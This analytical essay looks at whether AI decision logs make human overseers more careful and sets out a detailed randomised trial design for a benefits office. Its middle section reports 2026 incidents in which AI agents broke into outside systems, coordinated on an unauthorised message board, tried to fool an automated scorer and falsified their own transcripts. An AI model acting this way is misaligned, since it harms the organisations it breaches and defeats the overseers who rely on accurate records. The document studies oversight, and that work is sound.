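Defenders of audit trails can reply that most of these harms come from how people review and reward recorded decisions. An office that investigates only overrides will teach its staff not to override. One that also investigates accepted flags, and judges both by the evidence available at the time, gives staff less reason to favour either choice. The mock-jury studies support this reply, because jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate or could see that the radiologist had first read the scan independently.

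The reply is weaker where an office doesn't control who reads its records. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment expected the researchers to compare their performance with other radiologists' whether or not the AI's results would be saved. Nobody told them that a reader would judge overrides more harshly, so they may have imagined the lawyer themselves. A benefits office that promises its caseworkers a fair review can't promise that a court or a newspaper will read the same entry as generously.

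An experiment could test the reply by varying the record and the review separately. Some overseers would have no decision record traceable to them. Others would have one that nobody planned to review, one that supervisors would open only after a mistaken override, or one that supervisors would check by reviewing a random sample of all decisions. The researcher would plant errors in the AI's advice to see whether overseers got better at telling wrong advice from right, or just became more or less willing to reject it. The researcher would also ask overseers how much trouble they expected from each kind of mistake.

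If decisions got worse only when supervisors reviewed mistaken overrides, the defenders would be right, and offices could keep their logs and change their reviews. If decisions also got worse with a record that nobody planned to review, or with a balanced review that overseers trusted, the record itself would be part of the problem.

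## What records have done after something went wrong

An AI audit trail that makes nobody more careful could still be worth keeping if it lets people find out what happened in time to act. Three incidents in 2026 tested this. In each, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission while a company was testing or training them, and the company had records of what they did.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Another OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

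Except for Medicare, the dates below are the companies' own, taken from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released to the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
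|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 19 June, Australian time |
| Record | Agents' transcripts and messages, security alerts | Transcripts of test runs | OpenAI's records of agent runs, Services Australia's logs |
| First known reading | Related alerts on 27 June and 5 July, the attack itself from 19 July | 23 July | By 12 August at OpenAI, September at Services Australia |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | To those affected from 27 July, to the public on 30 July | To Services Australia on 10 September, to the public later that month |
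| Change in practice | Round-the-clock alerts, with a rule for pausing tests | Tests stopped on 23 July, more monitoring promised | Real-time monitoring, faster notification |

Anthropic does not say whether anyone had opened the relevant transcripts before 23 July. Information Age reports that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, was checking its own logs in September. It does not report what those logs had captured in June or whether anyone had looked at them sooner.

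### What investigators could establish

The most detailed reconstruction is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

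They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The transcripts also helped correct an early explanation of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone who believed the first explanation might have moved the answers somewhere safer and left the scorer unchanged.

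An ordinary log rarely contains this much about motives, but METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read this one. Those agents made mistakes, and METR took some time to notice that one had missed a large amount of data. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these cases were small tests of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. A hash chain wouldn't have prevented the falsification, because it protects an entry only after it is written.

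The agents had a reason to tamper because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. This is the only evidence from these incidents that anyone behaved differently because they expected a reader, and the agents responded by focusing on changing the record instead of following the rules. They were test subjects, not overseers, so their behavior is a weak basis for expecting the same of caseworkers.

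Outsiders can read a detailed account of why agents joined an attack, but not of why people let the hacking test continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the test and saw that agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI reports that advice in one sentence and gives no reason for it, and METR's agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

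### How long the records waited

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic started on 23 July and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been on file for at least 12 weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

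Routine spot checks would probably have missed the problem, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing even one of the six, and a reviewer who read 10% would have had a 47% chance. Anthropic found them because it searched specifically for internet access from tests that should have had none.

In the Medicare case, reading the record accounted for only part of the delay. During a review of earlier agent runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then took 29 days to email Services Australia. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

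OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Better logging at OpenAI would not have shortened those 29 days.

Slow reporting also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. The agency reported 117 of these breaches 50 or more days after learning of them.

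The Hugging Face attack differs from these cases because people read some of the warnings in time. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Another followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Staff investigated, took the server offline and repaired what they found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate at that point that the message board existed or what it meant, although responders had found it nine days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

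That judgment is easier to make in hindsight. To know whether the advice of 27 June was careless, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But the episode does show that a record can reach a reader quickly and still have little effect if the reader doesn't pass on what matters or doesn't stop anything.

Reading logs can also be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Few benefits offices have that much data to search, but they also have less money to spend on searching it.

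### The Post Office's audit data

The UK Post Office had a useful record for years and often failed to consult it. In 1999, its branches began keeping their accounts on Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs could make Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist.

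Fujitsu kept audit data on the transactions at each Post Office branch. The Post Office could request extracts, but subpostmasters had no direct access. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it knew. In many of those cases, there was no sign that anyone had obtained the audit data for the original prosecution. Some of the convictions had stood for more than 15 years. In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute, so that people didn't have to appeal individually.

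Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and its audit data could not have settled every dispute. The High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, so an investigator would still have had to ask who made an entry. But the data was an obvious place to start. The Post Office could request it but tended to trust Horizon's figures, and the subpostmasters, who had the most reason to doubt those figures, couldn't see it. A benefits office could avoid this by giving claimants a right to see the decision record for their own claim.

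### Whether anything changed afterwards

OpenAI says it now uses software to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

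That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its detection methods with this incident in mind, and an attack it has already studied is easier to recognise than a new one. The new rule on pausing may matter more than the earlier alert. On 27 June, staff had an alert and let the test run. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false before letting the test continue.

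KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and the company's own account. The records helped OpenAI see what to change, but it was also under pressure from Hugging Face's disclosure, the press and eventually a parliament. Nobody can say how much it would have changed if its staff had found the same evidence and no outsider had heard of it.

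### What incidents leave out

A log was running during every one of these failures, but we can't conclude from them that logs don't prevent failures, because investigators study cases where something went wrong. When a decision goes well because somebody expected the log to be read, there is no incident to investigate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI in the benefits office wrongly flags 1,000 honest claims in a year. Without a log, caseworkers miss 600 of these errors and suspend the payments. With a log, they are more careful and miss only 300. An investigator who opens the files on those 300 suspensions will find that each has a complete log entry and that the caseworker still made a mistake. If the log had made no difference, there would be 600 such files, and they would look the same as these 300. To judge whether the log helped, the investigator needs to know how many errors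 similar caseworkers miss without one, and the files don't contain that information.

The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample of all failures. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Anthropic found its three incidents by searching for them. Nolan (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. A company that never reads its transcripts may have no known incidents, so a rising count can mean either that agents are behaving worse or that staff have started to look.

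For the same reason, these cases can't show that logs had no effect on OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff. Both companies kept records throughout, and there is no comparable group of engineers who worked without them. The on-call staff might have been less careful on 27 June if nobody had been keeping a record, or they might have given the same advice.

### What a record is worth if it changes no decision

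The records in these cases did some good, even if logging never made any overseer more careful. One use was attribution. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, in which it also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then work out that they were probably investigating the same attack. Each had only part of the evidence, and Hugging Face could use its part to check OpenAI's account. Services Australia also searched its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted in its email.

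Attribution can be used to clear people as well as blame them, and some subpostmasters needed that protection and didn't get it. If a claimant loses a payment because the AI misread a payslip, a decision record showing what was on screen could protect a caseworker who had no way of seeing the mistake.

Records also helped people repair faults. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI identified a flaw in software from another company, JFrog, and reported it the next day, which let JFrog fix it for other customers too. The repair covered only what investigators had found by then, and the agents used a different flaw to reach the internet on 8 July.

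A record helps the people affected mainly by letting someone correct the mistake, and it helps them less the longer it goes unread. Suppose a software update causes the benefits office to suspend payments to five more households each week by mistake. The log doesn't prevent these mistakes, but if someone searches it after two weeks, the office can find the 10 households, pay them what it owes and fix the software. If nobody looks for 12 weeks, the office can identify the 60 households just as accurately, but some of them may have been evicted by then.

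## How to run a randomised trial of an AI audit trail

A randomised trial can estimate how many more payments would have been wrongly suspended without a log, which nobody can tell from the files on the 300 that were. It can do this because it assigns caseworkers to arrangements at random, so careful and careless people end up in every group.

The trial should take place in working benefits offices with real caseworkers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used novices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that most empirical studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks. A laboratory test is cheaper and makes a sensible pilot, but its participants have no manager, weekly target or colleagues to ask.

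### Measuring people who are not supposed to be recorded

An office can't simply switch off the log for half of its caseworkers, because it would then know very little about how they made their decisions. It could still see which payments went out, but only because the payment system also keeps records, so these caseworkers' work would still be partly recorded.

To avoid this, the trial should log everyone and vary what caseworkers know about the log and who reads it. This loses little, because only caseworkers' expectations about the log can affect their choices. But if most caseworkers already assume that the office records everything, the trial will understate the log's effect.

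The log records what caseworkers decided but not whether they were right, so the office also needs seeded errors. Researchers could take old claims that investigators have fully resolved, change the names and attach a wrong flag. The software would hold back the caseworker's decision so that nobody's payment changed. Some caseworkers phone employers to check a payslip, so someone on the research team would have to answer those calls.

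Airports already do this in live work, using software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Many airports retrain screeners who miss too many. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample, they judged that 34% had a visual glitch or showed something implausible, such as a gun where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. A false payslip might similarly stand out more in a thin file than in a full one, and caseworkers who recognise the tests will look more careful than they are.

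Seeded errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) asked people to search for rare targets in 250 images. When the researchers mixed in 50 test images with known targets, people found more of the targets in the ordinary images. The improvement seemed to come from expecting more targets, and applied mainly to targets that resembled those in the tests. The office should therefore seed the same number and types of error in every group, and use several types so that caseworkers don't just learn to look for duplicate payslips. Even then, the seeded errors may make everyone more careful and leave less for the log to improve.

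Becker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miyazaki that gives some reason to expect recording to have an effect. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, although it didn't reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

The office should seed both fraudulent claims without a flag and honest claims with one, and analyse them separately, because people may respond differently to the two kinds of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if the score was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

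Some of the wrong flags should have high scores. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident.

The trial also needs flags that the researchers know to be correct. Without them, a caseworker who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

#### Checking ordinary claims

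Independent experts should decide a random sample of ordinary claims again to check whether the seeded errors resemble real ones. They shouldn't see the AI's score, the caseworker's choice or the caseworker's trial group. If two experts each review 500 claims at 20 minutes per claim, the work takes about 333 hours in total.

The experts' own mistakes can also distort the results, even when they are rare. If 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and the experts misjudge 2% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones, they will label 68 flags as wrong, including 19 that are right. Seeded errors are a better main measure because the researchers know the correct answer in advance.

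Random assignment also lets researchers use ordinary claims to compare how many honest claimants each group correctly paid, without investigating the paid claims. Suppose the software randomly assigns 1,000 flagged claims to each of two groups, and investigators follow up every suspended payment. They find that one group suspended payments to 40 honest claimants and the other to 25. Both groups started with about the same number of honest claimants, so the second group must have correctly paid about 15 more.

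*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to bail decisions, where a court can't observe how someone would have behaved if the judge had decided differently. The reasoning gives the difference in errors between the groups but not the total number in either. It also requires that claimants don't know which group handles their claim, because knowing could change what they do.

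### Consent, deception and employment law

Logging what staff do without telling them would usually be unlawful in the EU, because the General Data Protection Regulation generally requires employers to tell people what personal data they collect and why. In Germany and some other countries, works councils, which represent employees, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. Every caseworker must therefore get at least a general notice, such as a statement that the office records how staff use its systems.

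The researchers shouldn't lie about collecting data, as Wilkins did, because staff could stop trusting their employer's later notices. Withholding part of the study's purpose is easier to justify. The office could tell all caseworkers that it is comparing several ways of running the claims system, that some claims are tests, and that it will explain the full purpose at the end. An ethics committee would have to decide whether this tells caseworkers enough and how they can refuse to take part.

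Even a vague announcement can change behaviour. In a study by Schwartz and colleagues, described in *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes*, households used 2.7% less electricity when postcards reminded them that they were in a study of electricity use. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure such effects, eight of them randomised. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* summarises the review as concluding that the effect exists but that little is known about its size.

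Caseworkers may become more careful because they are in a study, and if all of them do, the log will seem to add nothing. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, suspected that taking part had changed behaviour in their own trial of posters and leaflets about flu vaccination, because vaccination rose in both groups while public health data showed a fall. The office can look for such an effect by introducing test claims as a routine quality check a few months before the trial, then seeing whether the results change when it announces the study.

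Caseworkers will want to know whether their results could count against them. But promising that no decision will have consequences would remove one of the things the trial is supposed to test. A reasonable compromise is to not show managers how individual caseworkers did on seeded errors, and to let reviews of ordinary claims have the same consequences as they would after the trial.

The trial also affects claimants, who haven't agreed to take part. Before it starts, the office should decide how large a rise in wrongful suspensions would make it stop one of the arrangements, and ask someone outside the research team to watch for a rise that large.

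### The four groups

The office logs every caseworker in the same way and randomly assigns them to one of four groups.

| Group | What caseworkers get | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Only the general notice that law and ethics require | | |
| Notice | A specific message about what each decision record contains, repeated every month | Background | What knowing about the record does |
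| Review | The same message, plus supervisors who read a random sample of the caseworker's records and discuss them with the caseworker | Notice | What a reader, possible consequences and feedback do together |
| Reason | The same message, plus a required reason before every decision, whether the caseworker accepts or rejects the flag | Notice | What having to write does |

The system captures decisions in all four groups. Comparing the notice group with the background group tests the second step of the six-step chain, whether it matters that caseworkers know about the record. Comparing the review group with the notice group tests the third and fourth steps together, since a supervisor who reads a record can also praise or criticise the person who made it.

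Reviews also teach people what to look for. A caseworker who hears that they missed a duplicate payslip may check for duplicates from then on, even if they don't care who reads the log. To separate this learning from the effect of expecting a reader, the office could announce the reviews in week 1 but give no feedback until week 9. Any difference between the review and notice groups in the first eight weeks would then come from what caseworkers expect.

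Supervisors should give feedback only on ordinary claims. If they told the review group about the seeded errors it had missed, the AI would seem less accurate to caseworkers in that group than they had thought, and they might check more for that reason alone.

Having to write a reason doesn't correspond to a single step in the chain. It also takes extra time, which the office must allow for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes, in its principles for human oversight, that overriding should not harm someone's career by making them miss a workload target. If caseworkers in the reason group fall behind on a weekly target, they may rush their decisions, and the trial will partly measure the effect of the target.

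An office could add a group that gets both reviews and reasons to test whether they work better together. The notice, review, reason and combined groups would then form a factorial design, as in the antibiotic trial by Meeker and colleagues.

#### Varying how often supervisors read the log

Adding more review groups would show how the effect depends on the review rate. In the small model from earlier, checking becomes worthwhile when supervisors review about 6% of records. The office could review 2%, 6% and 20% of records in three groups, with the notice group as the 0% case, and tell each group its true rate.

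A jump between 2% and 6% would fit the model. A gradual rise would suggest that caseworkers have different tipping points, which is more realistic than a single shared one. If 2% worked as well as 20%, caseworkers might care mostly about whether anyone reads the log at all, and the office could save a lot of supervisors' time. The researchers should also ask caseworkers what they think the rate is.

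### Whom to randomise, and for how long

Researchers who test decision aids often randomise cases instead of the people who decide them. For example, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a risk score that helps a judge decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge got a printout with the score and a recommendation only for even-numbered cases.

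This is simple and hard to manipulate, but it assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect how the judge decides the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that assumption. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may ignore it in all of them.

In one of their models, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected is b + a × s, where s is the share of cases in which the judge sees a score. Suppose that b is 0.2 and a is 0.4, and that following every recommendation would raise the share of people who must pay bail by 30 percentage points. A judge who sees the score in half of the cases follows 40% of these recommendations when the score is shown, so the measured effect is 12 points (0.4 × 30). A judge who always sees the score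 follows 60%, and the effect is 18 points. A trial that showed each judge the score in a random half of cases would therefore miss a third of the effect of showing it in every case.

In another of their models, judges get tired of high-risk warnings, and randomising cases makes the effect look too large. Raji and Liu have tested these models only in simulations, partly with the Dane County data, so nobody knows how far real judges behave this way. Imai and colleagues looked for effects of one case on another and found no clear sign of any. Raji and Liu reply that the test only rearranged the order of the cases, so it couldn't detect a habit that depends on how often the judge sees a score overall.

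The problem would be worse with an audit trail, because caseworkers can't forget that they read a notice about the log. The office should therefore randomise caseworkers or whole teams. The software should still assign claims at random, so that no group gets easier ones. Claimants who come back should stay with the same group. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later court trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, that kept each defendant in the same condition for all their arrests.

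In the Utah trial, the judges decided from online files without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain nearly everything the judges had seen. A trial of an audit trail would benefit from the same access, which is another reason for the log to store what was on the caseworker's screen.

#### Caseworkers who talk to each other

If the office randomises individuals, caseworkers in the notice group may mention the message to colleagues in the background group. Suppose the notice raises the share of seeded errors that caseworkers catch from 40% to 50%, but 30% of the background group hears about it and reacts the same way. The background group then catches 43%, and the measured effect shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.

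Randomising teams that work in separate rooms or buildings reduces this problem but requires more caseworkers, because people in the same team tend to work alike. The sample-size calculation below compares these drawbacks.

#### Forty weeks

In a short trial, researchers could mistake a novelty effect for a lasting change. Kentucky's judges, for example, partly returned to their old habits after the bail reform. The Dane County trial assigned cases for about 30 months, partly to include enough of them.

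Forty weeks would be a reasonable minimum for the benefits office's trial. If each caseworker handles 50 flags a week, the software could add one seeded error and one flag known to be correct every week, which would give each caseworker 20 seeded errors in each half of a 40-week trial. The main result should come from the second half, when caseworkers have had time to notice whether anyone reads their records. The office should avoid changing the AI during the trial or, if it must, change it for every group on the same day.

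### How many caseworkers the trial needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two shares. If all cases were independent, each group would need

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] ÷ (P₂ − P₁)²

where

- m is the number of seeded errors per group
- P₁ and P₂ are the shares that the two groups catch
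- 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no real effect
- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real

To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, m = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 seeded errors per group.

But 20 decisions by the same caseworker aren't independent. A careful caseworker will catch many of the errors and a careless one few, so each additional case from the same person adds less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results from one person are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). The sample must grow by the design effect:

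design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of cases per caseworker. With n = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,116 seeded errors, which takes 56 caseworkers, or 224 for all four groups.

The table shows how the number changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Caseworkers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| 40 seeded errors per caseworker instead of 20 | 48 |
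| ρ is 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 38 |
| ρ is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 93 |
| The log raises the share caught to 45% instead of 50% | 222 |
| The trial makes three comparisons and corrects for this | 75 |
| 30% of the background group reacts to the notice | 115 |
| The office randomises teams of eight | 112 (14 teams) |

Doubling the number of seeded errors per caseworker reduces the number of caseworkers needed by only eight per group. If ρ is 0.1, each group needs at least 39 caseworkers however many errors are seeded, so recruiting more people helps more than testing the same people more often.

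The four groups allow three main comparisons: notice versus background, review versus notice, and reason versus notice. Each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.39 and raises the required sample to 75 caseworkers per group, or 300 in total.

The row for teams assumes a correlation of 0.02 between cases handled by different members of the same team, in addition to the 0.1 between cases handled by the same person. Under these assumptions, randomising teams takes about as many people as randomising individuals when 30% of the background group reacts to the notice. Teams are then the better choice, because the trial would estimate the full effect of 10 points instead of 7.

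To allow for caseworkers who leave, *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials* divides the required number by the share expected to stay, so 75 caseworkers become 84 if 10% leave. Caseworkers may also handle different numbers of cases, for example because some work part-time, and Rutterford and colleagues warn that the simple design effect is then too small. The software can largely avoid this by giving everyone the same number of seeded errors.

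Results from before the trial can reduce the number needed. If the researchers know how many seeded errors each caseworker caught in the months before, they can adjust for differences in how careful the caseworkers are. Rutterford and colleagues describe such baseline measurements as arguably the strongest way to reduce ρ.

An office that handles 2,000 flags a week at 50 per caseworker has 40 caseworkers, so the full trial would need at least eight offices of that size. Allowing for teams and three comparisons would raise the requirement to about 600 caseworkers in 15 or 16 offices. A national benefits agency might have enough.

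A single office could compare two groups of 20, but it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the log raised the share caught by at least about 17 percentage points. Background and review would be sensible groups to compare, since a large effect seems most likely between them. But the office couldn't then tell whether any benefit came from the notice, the reader or the feedback.

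#### Enough cases to detect harm

The calculation so far covers only wrong flags. The trial also needs enough known-correct flags to test whether caseworkers reject more of those too. With 20 of these per caseworker and ρ = 0.1, detecting a rise in mistaken rejections from 5% to 10% takes 63 caseworkers per group, and a rise from 5% to 8% takes 154.

A trial with 56 caseworkers per group could easily miss the smaller rise, in correct flags rejected, and that rise might still matter more than the benefit. If 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, catching 50% of them instead of 40% corrects 10 more decisions. Rejecting 8% of the 900 correct flags instead of 5% spoils 27 more. Known-correct flags are easier to find than wrong ones, so the office should consider including more of them in the trial.

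### Analysing the results

The researchers should publish their main comparisons and analysis plan before the trial starts, so that they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. They should compare caseworkers by the group they were assigned to, including those who never read the notice, because an office that introduces a log will also have staff who ignore its messages.

The researchers should report changes in sensitivity and criterion as well as the share of seeded errors caught. A single equation can estimate both changes, here for the review and notice groups:

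share of flags rejected = Φ(β₀ + β₁W + β₂G + β₃WG)

W is 1 for a wrong flag and 0 for a correct one. G is 1 for the review group and 0 for the notice group. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. The change in sensitivity (d′) is β₃, and the change in criterion is −(β₂ + ½β₃).

In the earlier invented example, where overrides almost tripled after logging began, β₂ is 0.80 and β₃ is −0.42, so sensitivity fell by 0.42 and the criterion by 0.59. A real analysis would also allow for differences in how strict caseworkers are and how hard flags are to judge.

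The Dane County results show why it's important to measure more than one outcome. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge didn't require cash bail in 74.8% of cases without the printout and 74.4% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues, also using 1,891 cases, found that the judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation 69.9% of the time without the printout and 75.5% with it. The judge responded to the advice, but the share of wrong decisions didn't significantly change. Researchers who measured only how often the judge required cash bail would have missed the response, and those who measured only agreement might have mistaken it for an improvement.

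The trial should also report how long each claim takes from when a caseworker opens the file, and how long claimants wait for a decision. Writing a reason might take 30 seconds and still save time overall if it prevents appeals.

Finally, the researchers should weigh wrongly accepted flags against wrongly rejected ones, using a ratio that the office sets before the trial. If wrongly accepting a flag counts as five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, catching 10 more wrong flags justifies up to 50 more mistaken rejections.

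#### If the groups don't differ

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the log has no effect. With 56 caseworkers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups in the share of seeded errors caught extends about 7 points either side of the estimate. If the review group's share is 2 points higher than the notice group's, the interval runs from about −5 to +9. The researchers could then say that reviews probably don't raise the share by 10 points, but they couldn't rule out a 6-point rise. With 20 caseworkers per group, the same estimate would have an interval from about −10 to +14, so they couldn't rule out a 10-point rise either.

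A narrow interval around zero would be useful, but the office would still want to know which step failed. To find out, the researchers should ask caseworkers at the end of the trial what they think the system records about them, how likely someone is to read an entry, and what would happen if a reader found a mistake. Asking earlier could draw the background group's attention to the log.

The researchers could then give a random half of the caseworkers extra time and a prize for each wrong flag they find, with a deduction for each correct flag they reject, for a few more weeks. If those caseworkers still don't get better at finding wrong flags, the problem is probably missing information or skill, which no audit trail would fix.

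### How the trial can fail

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers don't read the notice | In the final questions, the notice group knows no more about the log than the background group |
| The background group hears about the notice | Its answers about the log match the notice group's, especially in offices where the groups mix |
| Caseworkers recognise the seeded errors | They catch far more of them than of the real errors that the independent experts find |
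| Supervisors skip reviews | The number of completed reviews is below the rate that the office announced |
| The study itself makes everyone careful | All groups catch more seeded errors than before the announcement |
| The seeded errors are too easy or too hard | Every group catches nearly all of them or nearly none |
| Caseworkers pass difficult claims to colleagues in other groups | The person who decides a claim is often not the person the software gave it to |
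| Caseworkers enter stock phrases as reasons | The same few sentences appear in many records |
| People leave some groups more than others | The number of caseworkers who finish differs between groups |
| The effect fades | The groups differ in the first 20 weeks but not in the last 20 |

The researchers can find several of these problems in a pilot with one or two teams, as long as those teams don't take part in the main trial. A month is enough to learn whether the seeded claims look real, whether supervisors have time for the reviews and whether anyone reads the notice. The pilot can also provide a rough estimate of ρ, but 16 caseworkers are too few for a precise one, so the researchers should plan for a higher value too.

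## What can be learned without randomising

Few organisations will run a trial across 16 offices, but many will install or upgrade a log anyway. Some offices will get theirs before others, and some decisions will go to a reviewer while similar ones don't. Researchers can learn from these differences, but each comparison depends on an assumption that random assignment would make unnecessary.

### When a better log looks like better behaviour

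The researcher first has to decide what to count, because a new log can change the count even when overseers behave the same way. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and caseworkers override 8% of them both before and after the office replaces its log. The old log missed half of the overrides, perhaps because caseworkers could make changes directly in the payment system. The new log captures 95%, so recorded overrides rise from 400 to 760 a year.

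| | Old log | New log |
|---|---|---|
| Actual overrides | 800 (8%) | 800 (8%) |
| Share of overrides captured | 50% | 95% |
| Recorded overrides | 400 (4%) | 760 (7.6%) |

Recorded overrides almost double although nobody behaves differently. Adding a comparison office that keeps the old log doesn't help, because its recorded override rate stays at 4% and the new log seems to have raised overrides by 3.6 percentage points.

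The same problem can hide a real change. If the new log frightened caseworkers into overriding only 4.2% of recommendations, it would record 4%, as before, and the researcher would miss that overrides had almost halved.

Running both logs side by side for a month would show how many decisions the new one records that the old one misses. The researcher can use payment records to find decisions that both logs miss. If the AI recommended suspending a payment and the money went out anyway, someone probably overrode the recommendation.

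An outcome that people outside the office produce is safer. A tribunal's count of upheld appeals doesn't depend on how many entries the log captures, so it would stay the same in this example. However, the count can still change because claimants may be able to obtain the new record. More of them may then appeal, and more may win because they have better evidence. The table uses invented numbers.

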